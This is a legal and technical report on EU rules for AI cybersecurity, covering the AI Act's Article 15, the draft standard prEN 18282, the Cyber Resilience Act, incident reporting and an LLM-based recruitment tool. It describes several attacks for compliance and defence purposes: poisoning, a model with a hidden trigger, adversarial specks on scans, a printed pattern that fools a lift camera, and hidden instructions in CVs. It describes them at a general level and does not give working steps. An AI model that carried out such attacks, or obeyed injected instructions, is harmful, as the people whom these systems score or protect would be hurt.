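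The standards are late partly because the committees struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover, as the Joint Research Centre explained in a 2024 brief. CEN-CENELEC had set itself a due date of 27 August 2025 for sending prEN 18282 to public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. It sent the draft out on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late.

### The steps in prEN 18282

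Anyone can read the draft's contents list, introduction, scope and many of its definitions for free. The requirements, in clauses 5 to 12, are in the paid text, and the German edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft costs at least €149.80. The free preview shows the order of the work, but readers have to infer from the headings what a provider must do at each step.

The lender's scan reader, which fraudsters trick with faint specks, is a useful test case. After a clause on the overall framework, the steps would probably look like this:

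1. **Circumstances (clause 6).** The provider describes where and how the bank uses the system and what needs protecting. This would include the upload channel for mortgage brokers that bypasses the filter.
2. **Vulnerabilities (clause 7).** The model misreads figures when a scan contains certain specks.
3. **Threats (clause 8).** Fraudsters can submit doctored scans and try again under another name.
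4. **Risks (clause 9).** The provider estimates how often this would succeed and how much harm it would do, then decides which risks it can accept.
5. **Measures (clause 10).** The provider chooses defences, such as a filter.
6. **Tests (clause 11).** Testers attack the system to find out whether the defences work.
7. **Documentation (clause 12).** The provider records all of this and tells the bank what it needs to know in the instructions for use.

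Starting with the circumstances is sensible, because a provider who started with the model could easily overlook the brokers' channel. The clause on testing has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial and confidentiality tests, and another for "composite and red-team testing", which presumably means attacking the whole system. If so, the draft combines the two approaches to Article 15 discussed earlier, testing the parts and the whole. The clause also has a heading for "life cycle triggers", which are probably events, such as retraining, after which the provider must test again.

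The draft definition of cybersecurity risk needs correcting. CEN-CENELEC bases it on the Cyber Resilience Act, and a note describes the harm as "harm to an organization", whereas Article 9 of the AI Act is about harm to people. If someone hacked a mortgage broker and altered its clients' scans so that the model read higher debts, the bank would lose a little business, but the applicants might lose the homes they hoped to buy. A provider who followed the note would rate this risk as small. The drafters probably did not intend that, since their introduction mentions health, safety and fundamental rights, and they also include the AI Act's own definition of risk. But the note should still be removed, because the Joint Research Centre had specifically asked for standards that address risks to individuals.

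### Five threats and five aims

Clause 10 covers the five threats that Article 15(5) lists. The middle column below summarises the draft's definitions, and the examples are made up.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Example for the scan reader |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates training data, or data the system retrieves during use | Slips wrongly labelled scans into the training data |
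| Model poisoning | Tampers with the parameters, the training process or a pre-trained component | Publishes a free text-recognition model with a hidden trigger |
| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | Supplies inputs that make the model go wrong | Adds specks to a scan |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts or infers training data, parameters or hidden instructions | Recovers a customer's statement from the model |
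| Model flaws | Exploits a weakness in the model's design or implementation | Lists debts on page 11 because the model reads only ten pages |

The draft covers each threat under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The 25 combinations take up about eleven pages, so each gets less than half a page on average. A short additional part deals with generative models.

"Detect" includes noticing attempts that fail. "Control" means limiting or managing the consequences over time. The free text does not include the definitions of the other three aims, but responding presumably means acting during an attack, and resolving means removing its cause. For adversarial attacks on the scan reader, a provider might fill in the row like this:

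| Aim | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Train the model on doctored scans as well as genuine ones |
| Detect | Filter incoming scans and compare the model's reading with figures from the applicant's bank |
| Respond | Hold the application, alert the security team and have a clerk read the statement |
| Resolve | Retrain the model on the new type of doctored scan, test it again and recheck recent loans |
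| Control | Lend no more than €5,000 on the basis of a scan alone |

The last measure reduces the loss from each successful fraud but does not make the model harder to fool. If six frauds a year still succeed and the average fraudster would otherwise borrow €40,000, the limit reduces the yearly loss from €240,000 to at most €30,000. However, honest customers who want to borrow more than the limit must prove their debts in another way.

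Some of the draft's definitions go further than Article 15. The Article mentions poisoning of training data, while the draft also includes poisoning of data that a system looks up during use. The draft defines "model input theft" as unauthorised access to a model's inputs. This seems to cover a cloud host reading a patient's record in the server's memory, a case that fits the wording of Article 15(5) poorly. The draft's scope also includes organisational solutions, which paragraph 5 does not mention, but the annex of recommended organisational controls is only informative, so providers would not have to follow it.

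The draft is inconsistent about whether a loan applicant who doctors a statement counts as an attacker. It refers to "unauthorized third parties" in one place and "malicious third parties" in another. But its definition of direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model harmful instructions as part of the input, does not require unauthorized access. By that logic, an applicant who is allowed to upload a document can still be an attacker.

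The meaning of "model flaws" also remains unclear. CEN-CENELEC defines a flaw as a weakness that somebody exploits, but adds in a note that flaws exist independently of attacks. The heading for the corresponding test refers to "exploitation", which supports the narrower reading. On that reading, ordinary model mistakes are not a cybersecurity problem.

### What the draft leaves out

prEN 18282 does not cover conventional IT security, such as the password on the results database. A provider could therefore follow the whole standard and still have to show by other means that the rest of the system is secure.

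The boundary is not always clear. The draft defines an attack in which someone hides malicious code in a model file, and the code runs when the software loads the file. The code may be ordinary malware, and an ordinary scanner may catch it. A careful provider would cover this attack in both sets of security documents.

The draft also recognises that not every risk can be removed, and it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. A more controversial rule allows justified alternatives to techniques that are "not reasonably attainable". For example, if the lender's software firm licensed its text-recognition model from another company and cannot retrain it, getting the figures directly from the applicant's bank would be a good substitute, and possibly a better defence.

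But another firm could call adversarial training unattainable because it costs too much. For a credit-scoring system, nobody outside the company has to read the justification before the system goes on sale. It is also uncertain whether a provider who uses a substitute would keep the full presumption of conformity. The rule is in the draft's introduction, although standards bodies normally put requirements in the numbered clauses. Moving it into those clauses and explaining "reasonably" would help both honest providers and the authorities.

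### Pass marks

CEN-CENELEC says the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. Most likely, the provider sets the numerical limit and the standard regulates how it does so. The contents list suggests this because five headings start on the page that contains the acceptance criteria, which leaves room for only a few paragraphs. The draft covers high-risk systems in every sector, and a table of maximum attack success rates for scan readers, CV sorters and medical devices would not fit in that space.

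Criteria of that kind can still be objective. Suppose testers attack the lender's complete system with 200 doctored scans and 20 succeed. The success rate is 10%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 6.6% to 14.9%. If the provider has set a limit of 10%, the system passes on the measured rate but fails if the upper end of the interval has to be below the limit. A standard could settle which of the two counts. It could also require the provider to let the testers know how the filter works. (The draft has a heading for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, so it may well do this.)

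The provider could still set the limit at 15%, in which case the same system would pass either way. Somebody has to judge whether 15% is acceptable, but prEN 18282 does not establish its own risk management system. That judgement is covered by a companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went to enquiry in the same month. A provider with only the cybersecurity standard would know how to organise the tests but might not know what result was good enough.

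### Accuracy, robustness and the missing benchmarks

Accuracy and robustness were originally going to share one document, prEN 18229-2. Listings from August 2026 show a separate part on accuracy, prEN 18229-4. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, this part contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance and is not specific to any sector. The summary does not mention robustness. Robustness most likely stays in Part 2, but this is a guess based on the numbering.

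Splitting accuracy and robustness into two parts could cause practical problems. If the Commission cites the accuracy part first, the provider of a sepsis model would get a presumption of conformity for accuracy but have to make its own case for robustness. The two parts also need compatible metrics. If the provider declares sensitivity under one part and reports the AUROC before and after a change in the patients under the other, a hospital still won't know how many more sepsis cases the model would miss after the change. Somebody also has to decide how much accuracy a provider may give up for robustness, and that can't be settled in either part alone.

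Because the accuracy part covers all sectors, it is unlikely to contain a minimum sensitivity for melanoma detectors. Benchmarks under Article 15(2) could fill some of that gap. A melanoma benchmark might be a fixed set of photographs, including enough melanomas on dark skin, with one scoring method. Buyers could then compare two detectors directly. The photographs would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

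Article 15(2) does not seem to have led to any official benchmark so far. The Commission's duty to encourage benchmarks applies only "as appropriate" and has no deadline. The standardisation request overlaps with this duty because it includes accuracy metrics for particular kinds of systems where justified. Some of the missing methods may therefore arrive as standards instead.

### The dispute over the fast track

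Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards bodies would miss their August deadline and were taking "extraordinary measures" to save time. In October, their technical boards went further by letting a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft that wins its enquiry vote to be published without the formal vote, the usual second vote by the national standards bodies.

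The case for the fast track is that late standards hurt the companies with the fewest resources. Without a standard, a large bank can pay specialists to show in its own way that it complies, but a start-up that sells a credit-scoring model often cannot. National bodies also still vote at the enquiry stage, and the public can comment through them.

The argument against dropping the formal vote is that national bodies use it to check how the drafters handled their comments. If comments on prEN 18282 led the drafters to rewrite the acceptance criteria, for example, the national bodies would never vote on the new version. A small drafting group also gives more influence to its few members, and large companies can most easily spare staff for such work.

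Critics have also complained more generally about secrecy in the drafting of these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, took a complaint to the EU's ombudsman. On 27 November 2026, the ombudswoman called on the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission told the Ombudsman during the inquiry that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law, which is why the standards should not depend on a handful of unknown experts.

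So far the process has been more open than the critics feared, at least for the quality management standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC put it to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC took part in the drafting from the beginning and welcomed the result. The Lithuanian project page for CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft also lists a formal vote after the enquiry, so the drafters might not skip that step.

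They have less reason to use it now that the Annex III rules start only in December 2027. A formal vote takes about two months. That delay is reasonable if the drafters change the acceptance criteria or the rule on alternative measures, but hardly justified if they only correct the wording.

### What providers can rely on now

The enquiry on prEN 18282 closed in mid-July 2026, and its outcome does not appear to be public. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. After publication, the Commission must review the standard before citing it in the Official Journal.

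EN 18286 is the first standard written to support the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October, three months later. At the same speed, the Commission would cite the cybersecurity standard in mid-April 2027, less than eight months before the Annex III rules apply. Citation could easily take longer, because the Commission has to judge whether the technical criteria are adequate for Article 15.

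EN 18286 covers how a company defines, implements and maintains a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The lender's software firm could use it to decide who approves test reports and who may replace the model file. But a firm with excellent procedures can still have a scan reader that fails on half of all doctored statements. Following EN 18286 does not create a presumption that the model is accurate, robust or secure.

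Until the Commission cites a standard for those properties, providers have to show by other means that they comply. Under Annex IV, if they have not applied harmonised standards, their technical documentation must describe in detail how they meet the requirements and list any other standards they used. These can include international standards, which are useful for test methods but give no presumption of conformity under the Act. The Commission could also adopt its own common specifications, which would give that presumption.

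The lack of standards has a more immediate effect on providers of some biometric systems. They may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment.

The cover of prEN 18282 warns that the draft may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European standard. The draft is still a good checklist. Its 25 combinations of threat and aim come almost directly from Article 15(5), so they are unlikely to change much, but the acceptance criteria might. A provider that tests now should keep the doctored scans, the raw results and the reasons for the limits it chose, so that it can check the old results against the final criteria and repeat only the tests whose results no longer meet them.

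## The Cyber Resilience Act: when product security counts as AI Act security

The draft AI cybersecurity standard leaves out conventional IT security, such as the password on a lender's results database. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), covers that security. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system that complies with the CRA also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if three conditions are met.

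### What the CRA covers

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. A product includes its remote data processing if the manufacturer developed or commissioned the software that does it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The law firm CMS gives the example of a cloud service that lets people control a smart thermostat from an app.

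A lift maker might use a camera and a model to detect people in the doorway so that the doors don't close on them. Building managers might set the door timing in an app that works through the maker's server. The camera, model, app and server software would all be part of one product, even though managers download the app separately. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, likewise treats a printer and its downloadable drivers as one product.

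Annex I of the CRA contains the essential requirements. Part I covers the product, which must have secure default settings, control access and protect its data and programs against tampering. The lift's controller, for example, should reject a model file that did not come from the manufacturer. Part II covers the manufacturer's processes, such as testing security regularly, fixing vulnerabilities without delay and distributing updates. The manufacturer must therefore deal with a vulnerability that a researcher reports three years after the sale.

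This second duty lasts for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The support period is clearer than the undefined "lifecycle" in Article 15, but it applies only to security.

Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Their other duties start on 11 December 2027. The AI Act's rules for Annex III systems start nine days earlier, and its rules for Annex I systems, such as the lift doors, start almost eight months later.

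The two laws also treat old designs differently. Under the AI Act, new units of an unchanged type count as already on the market, but under the CRA the European Commission counts each piece of hardware separately. If the lift maker first sells its door system in 2027 and never changes the design, a unit it sells in 2030 must meet the CRA but not Article 15.

### The three conditions

The rule itself, in the European Union's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), sets these conditions:

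1. The product meets the requirements in Part I of Annex I.
2. The manufacturer's processes meet the requirements in Part II.
3. The EU declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

Summaries of the rule tend to omit the third condition. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes CRA compliance as a substitute for AI Act compliance once a product satisfies Annex I, and Taylor Wessing describes it similarly. But if a lift maker had good passwords, encryption and updates but never considered whether a printed pattern can hide a person from the camera, its declaration would fall short of Article 15.

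The third condition requires a provider to show that it meets Article 15 in order to count as meeting it. The provider avoids a second set of paperwork but still has to do the analysis. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the CRA risk assessment should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's behaviour, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and risks to fundamental rights where relevant. The declaration also has to cover confidentiality attacks where they matter, because Article 15 mentions them, although the recital does not.

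A declaration of conformity is usually only a page or two long, so the supporting evidence has to be in the technical documentation. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) shows one way to organise that evidence. For a security monitoring product in which a language model helps to respond to attacks, it maps the product's risks to conventional and AI-specific controls, and those controls to the CRA's objectives. A provider of a high-risk system could extend the same record to cover Article 15 of the AI Act.

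The recitals also limit the benefit to the requirements that the declaration covers. If the lift maker's declaration covers printed patterns but not poisoning, the maker must show separately that it has protected its training data.

Article 12 leaves accuracy and robustness entirely to the AI Act. For the lift doors, the division looks like this:

| What the lift maker has to show | Part of Article 15 | Can the CRA declaration cover it? |
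|---|---|---|
| The model detects people, including small children, reliably enough | Accuracy | No |
| The doors stay safe when dust blurs the picture | Robustness | No |
| The controller rejects an altered model file | Cybersecurity | Yes |
| The doors stay safe when somebody uses a printed pattern to fool the camera | Cybersecurity | Yes, if the risk assessment and tests include such attacks |

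The European Parliament and Council repeated the rule in Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it more visible, not to change how the two laws fit together.

### Who checks the product

The AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers the CRA as well. For the lift doors, this is the procedure in lift law. The notified body can check the CRA requirements at the same time, provided the authority that designated it has confirmed that it meets the CRA's conditions for such bodies. A company that sells credit-scoring software for banks to install would assess its own product under both laws.

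Products that the CRA lists as "important" or "critical" are an exception. Suppose a company sells a face-recognition system that identifies people at a factory gate. The system is high-risk under Annex III, and it is probably also an important product, because the CRA's list includes biometric access readers. If the company has applied harmonised AI standards, it may assess its own system under the AI Act. But an outside body must examine the system's cybersecurity unless the company has also fully applied a CRA standard or obtained a suitable certificate. *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls this a split assessment. The result is rather odd, because nobody outside the company checks how often the system confuses two workers, even though an outsider checks whether an attacker can fool it.

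### Who cannot use Article 12

The CRA excludes medical devices covered by the EU's two device regulations. The providers of the melanoma detector and the sepsis model must therefore demonstrate compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 directly, alongside the security requirements in device law.

**Systems for a company's own use** are also outside the CRA, which covers only products supplied on the market. A bank that builds its own credit scorer is a provider under the AI Act but has no CRA declaration to rely on.

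The status of **web services** is less clear. CMS says that the CRA does not cover a standalone web app that people only open in a browser. Taylor Wessing treats cloud-based recruitment software as a product with digital elements because it exchanges data with company databases. The European Commission gives Taylor Wessing's view some support by referring to software that manufacturers offer for "download or remote access". CMS has the better argument, because the CRA covers remote processing only as part of a product, and a customer who opens a website has not received a product. If the same company also supplied an app that needed the cloud service, the service would fall under the CRA.

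A camera system that stops a factory robot must comply with the CRA, but Article 15 of the AI Act no longer binds its provider directly. Article 12 of the CRA lets product security count as AI Act security only under Article 15. Robot makers will therefore have to demonstrate their security twice unless the Commission repeats that rule when it adds AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

Providers outside the CRA may eventually be able to use a cybersecurity certificate. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system certified under a scheme from the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Such schemes can cover services as well as products. But the first one took more than four years to develop and mainly suits items such as chips and smart cards. There does not appear to be a scheme for AI systems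 yet. The Commission's January 2026 proposal to replace the Cybersecurity Act would set a default of 12 months for developing a scheme, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*.

### Can a model ship "without known exploitable vulnerabilities"?

Annex I requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where applicable and based on the risk assessment. Yet every classifier in the earlier attack tests had adversarial examples, and its developers knew this. The requirement has at least three possible readings.

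Article 15 requires providers to detect and respond to adversarial attacks, which makes sense only if they may sell models that somebody can attack. The strictest reading therefore can't be right, because it would ban the sale of any product that contains such a model.

The CRA treats susceptibility to adversarial examples as a vulnerability. Its definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility", and its recital on AI systems lists adversarial attacks under "AI specific vulnerabilities". This wording rules out a very lenient reading in which adversarial examples are only a general property of trained models, much as people are open to deception.

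The third reading depends on the word "exploitable". A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". The European Commission adds that some vulnerabilities can be used only in a laboratory or simulation. Suppose testers can fool the lift's model by changing each pixel of the digital picture by 3%. That weakness is not exploitable if attackers can't alter the picture between the camera and the model. If a pattern on a T-shirt hides its wearer from the model in eight of ten attempts, that weakness is exploitable unless the lift also has an infrared sensor that stops the doors.

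This reading is the most convincing, and it again means that the assessment depends on the complete system. The same model could be acceptable in a lift with a second sensor but not in a lift without one.

What the manufacturer knows also matters. In the European Commission's draft, a vulnerability can become known through a public database, a researcher's report, prominent media coverage or the manufacturer's own tests. A lift maker would have a poor defence if it claimed ignorance because it had never attacked its model, since the CRA requires regular security tests and the risk assessment should consider adversarial attacks.

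If testers find the T-shirt pattern a week before release, the maker has to weigh how serious it is, how easily someone could use it and what harm it could do. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) reports that the Commission's final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, accepts some reasons for not fixing a vulnerability at once, such as being able to fix several problems together in a slightly later release. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons by themselves.

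The draft's section on known vulnerabilities does not mention trained models. The Commission has been working on separate guidance about how the CRA and the AI Act fit together, but it does not appear to be out yet. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions* that the participants listed scope, definitions, overlapping duties, assessments and reporting as open questions.

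### What it means to patch a model

A programmer can often patch ordinary software by changing a few faulty lines. But retraining a model on pictures of the T-shirt changes parameters throughout the model, so its output may also change for people in plain shirts.

Suppose the maker has 1,000 lifts in use, and in each of them someone is in the way of the closing doors 50 times a day, which makes 18.25 million times a year in total. Retraining reduces the pattern's success rate from 80% to 10%, but raises the share of ordinary passengers the model misses from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. With 20 attacks a year, retraining prevents 14 successful attacks but adds 365 missed passengers. This makes the product more secure but less safe, and the CRA declaration would not show it because the declaration does not cover accuracy.

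A better remedy would be an infrared sensor or a software update that closes the doors more slowly when the picture looks unusual. The CRA allows such alternatives. Sorena, a vendor that summarises the Commission's published answers on the CRA, says manufacturers need not patch every vulnerability. Depending on the risk, new settings or a warning to customers may be enough.

Retraining can also have different legal consequences under the two laws. Under the CRA, a security update that lowers the risk and leaves the intended purpose unchanged is not a substantial modification. Under the AI Act, unplanned retraining could be a substantial modification, because a threefold rise in missed passengers might well affect compliance. The lift maker should therefore include emergency retraining in its original plan and set a minimum accuracy that each new version must reach.

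If the lift maker built its model on a public one and the pattern fools the public model too, the CRA requires the maker to tell whoever maintains the public model and to share any fix it has developed. The European Commission exempts a manufacturer that has copied an open-source component and no longer relies on its maintainer for new versions. It is unclear whether retraining a public model once is enough to qualify. A model fix is harder to share than a fix to ordinary code, because the new parameters may reveal pictures from the maker's training data.

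### One misread picture, two kinds of failure

Suppose that in October 2028 the lift doors close on a passenger and break her arm so badly that she needs surgery. The camera was working, but the model classified the image as an empty doorway, and a technician finds a mark on the lens. The failure is a matter of robustness if the mark is grease, but of cybersecurity if somebody stuck a clear film with a printed pattern on the lens to cause the failure.

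The incident reports depend on both the cause and the harm:

| Cause | Nobody hurt | Passenger seriously hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Grease | No incident report | AI Act report within 15 days |
| Attacker's film | CRA reports: early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix | AI Act report and CRA reports |

Article 20 of the AI Act may require the maker to inform the market surveillance authority about the grease even if nobody is hurt, because doors that close on people present a risk. The CRA reports go to a national cyber-incident team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If attackers instead broke into the update server, that could be a "severe incident", and the final report would be due one month after the 72-hour notification.

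The maker must also inform affected customers about the attack. According to the European Commission, the maker may share the technical details only with people who need them. For example, it could tell building managers to check their lenses without publishing the pattern.

At first, nobody knows which row of the table applies. The AI Act deadline runs anyway, since it depends on the injury and the system's likely role in it, not on anyone's intent. The CRA deadlines start only when the maker becomes aware that somebody has exploited a vulnerability. cyberresilienceact.eu describes the Commission's test as an initial assessment that reaches "a reasonable degree of certainty". The deadlines could work out as follows:

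| Day | What happens | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The building manager reports the injury | The AI Act's 15 days begin |
| 1 | The technician finds the mark and preserves it | No CRA deadline yet |
| 5, noon | A laboratory finds that the mark is a film with a pattern that fools the model | The CRA deadlines begin |
| 6, noon | | CRA early warning due |
| 8, noon | | CRA notification due |
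| 15 | | AI Act report due |
| 20 | The maker releases a fix | |
| 34 | | Final CRA report due |

This rule seems to reward a manufacturer for being slow with the laboratory test. The draft guidance counters this by stressing prompt investigation, and Article 73 of the AI Act also requires the provider to investigate without delay. ENISA's reporting platform does not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so the manufacturer needs its own dated notes.

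Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes of the incident. If the maker sends a retrained model to every lift on day 2, it may destroy the evidence. It should take the lift out of service, copy the old model and the camera pictures, and inform the authority before it changes anything.

If a cleaner has already wiped the lens, the cause may never become clear. The maker then has to file the AI Act report and should describe both possible causes in it. The CRA does not require a report without reliable evidence of an attack, but it allows voluntary ones. A voluntary report is sensible here because another lift maker may have found the same film on a lens.

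Grease can also lead to a security problem. Once the maker learns that a smear of a certain shape makes the doorway look empty, it knows of a weakness that an attacker could exploit. No 24-hour deadline applies, because nobody has exploited the weakness, but the maker has to handle it as a vulnerability and must consider it before selling the next unit. Keeping the doors open whenever the camera's view is unclear would deal with both accidental and deliberate smears.

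### Duties of hospitals and banks

Companies that use AI systems can have cybersecurity duties of their own. NIS2, the EU directive on cyber risk management, covers sectors such as energy, transport and health. Its Article 21 lists minimum measures, which *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* describes as existing best practice. For example, a hospital under NIS2 that uses the sepsis model must consider the security of its suppliers. It must also report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

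Banks instead follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. They must report a major IT incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Their contracts with software suppliers must also cover matters such as help during incidents.

Suppose a faulty update causes a bank's document-reading software to misread 10,000 scanned bank statements. Even though nobody attacked the system, the bank may have to report a major incident to its financial supervisor within a day, while the software firm may have nothing to report under the CRA without an attack. The bank's contract should therefore require the firm to report serious malfunctions whatever the cause.

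### Liability for the injured passenger

The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from manufacturers without proving negligence. It applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product even when customers use it as an online service, so it also covers web services that the CRA probably excludes.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. The passenger's lawyer could quote the EU AI Office (2025), which has said that a high-risk system that is not cybersecure is by definition not safe under the AI Act. If the passenger shows that the lift maker breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker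 proves otherwise.

Freshfields explains that a manufacturer that can still update its product after the sale generally remains liable for a defect caused by the lack of a security update it could have supplied. If the lift maker knew about the film for six months and did nothing, it can't argue that the lift was safe on the day of sale.

The cause matters much less for the passenger's claim than for the reporting duties. Doors that close on people because of a greasy lens are probably defective. If an attacker exploited a defect, the maker still owes the passenger the same compensation. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so a borrower who does not get a loan because someone tampered with a credit scorer would need another legal basis for a claim.

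## A language model inside a recruitment tool: who answers for the model

A lift maker that trained its own model can retrain it when testers find a weakness, but many companies can't because they build their products on somebody else's model.

Suppose a software firm, the tool maker, sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool maker pays a model company for access to a large language model over the internet. The tool extracts the text of each CV and sends it to the model with the job description and instructions. The model returns a score from 0 to 100, and every applicant who scores 70 or more goes on a shortlist. A recruiter at the employer reads the shortlist and decides whom to interview.

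*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* covers this kind of arrangement. The paper, by academic researchers and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements and 488 questions for the tool maker.

### Who owes what

The tool maker is the provider of a high-risk AI system, so Article 15 applies to it in full, even for errors that come from the model. The model company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model and has a separate, shorter list of duties. Most of those duties have applied since August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk rules start.

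| Duty | Article | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of the hiring tool | 15 | Tool maker |
| Technical documentation for authorities, on request | 53(1)(a) | Model company |
| Information for companies that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | Model company |
| Copyright policy and public summary of the training content | 53(1)(c) and (d) | Model company |
| Model evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | 55(1) | Model company, if the model poses systemic risk |
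| Written agreement on information, access and assistance | 25(4) | Both |

Systemic risk means that a very capable model could do serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Fine-tuning the model on past job applications would rarely change this division. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that modify a model become its provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than a small software firm would use for fine-tuning.

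An employer can take on the tool maker's role by accident. If its recruiters start ranking CVs with a general-purpose chatbot, they may have changed the chatbot's intended purpose. If so, Article 25(1) makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then give the employer the same help that a hospital gets when it retrains a sepsis model itself, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

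### What the model company has to tell the tool maker

Article 53(1)(b), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires the model company to give the tool maker information that provides "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and enables the tool maker to comply with the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum this information must contain.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* criticises that list as too general. The fuller documentation in Annex XI, including training methods and the reasons for design choices, goes only to authorities. A voluntary documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models largely keeps to the same limits. The tool maker is therefore legally responsible for a component that it may not be allowed to examine.

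Article 25(4) is meant to fill the gap with a written agreement, which must specify the information, technical access and other help that the tool maker needs to "fully comply" with the Act. In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and make breaches punishable. The amended paragraph, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, now explicitly names suppliers of an "AI model".

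A small tool maker may struggle to negotiate such an agreement with one of the world's largest companies. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may recommend voluntary contract terms, but it had not published any when the recruitment paper appeared. The tool maker does have one argument based on the law's wording. Article 53(1)(b) expressly protects trade secrets, and Article 25(5) does the same for information under Article 25(2) and (3), but not for the agreement under Article 25(4). Trade secret law still applies, but a model company can't assume that the Article 53 minimum is enough.

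Article 53(2) exempts a company that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence from both documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of open-source components from its requirement for a written agreement, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, Article 25(4) requires a company that lets anybody download its model to have a written agreement with every tool maker that builds a high-risk system on it, even though the company may not know who they are.

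For Article 15, the information gap is smaller than the criticism suggests. The tool maker can test how well the tool ranks accountants without knowing how the model company trained the model. General benchmark scores would be of little help. The table uses subjects from the questionnaire to show what the tool maker can't find out alone.

| Subject | What the tool maker can test | What it needs from the model company |
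|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well the tool ranks its own test CVs | Whether those CVs could have been in the training data |
| Robustness | What happens with unusual layouts or when the model doesn't respond | Known limitations, and how long each version will stay available |
| Cybersecurity | Whether hidden instructions change the ranking | Known vulnerabilities, and a way to verify which version is running |

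### Measuring accuracy when there is no right answer

No test can establish who is the third-best applicant for an accounting job the way a laboratory can establish whether a mole is a melanoma, so the tool maker has to combine several imperfect measures.

The most obvious measure is **agreement with human rankings**. Suppose recruiters rank five applicants A, B, C, D, E, and the tool ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The tool puts eight of the ten possible pairs in the same order as the recruiters, so the agreement is 80%. Kendall's tau, a common statistic, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Tau ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

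Whether 80% is good depends on how often recruiters agree with one another. If each recruiter independently orders 15% of pairs differently from a shared ranking, two recruiters will agree on only about 75% of pairs (0.85² + 0.15²). A tool that reproduced the shared ranking perfectly would agree with a single recruiter on only 85%. A declaration should therefore give the agreement rate between recruiters next to the tool's figure.

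High agreement with recruiters can also mean that the tool has copied their prejudices. Comparing scores with later job performance partly avoids this problem, but the employer only has performance data for the people it hired, so the comparison leaves out any excellent applicants the tool rejected.

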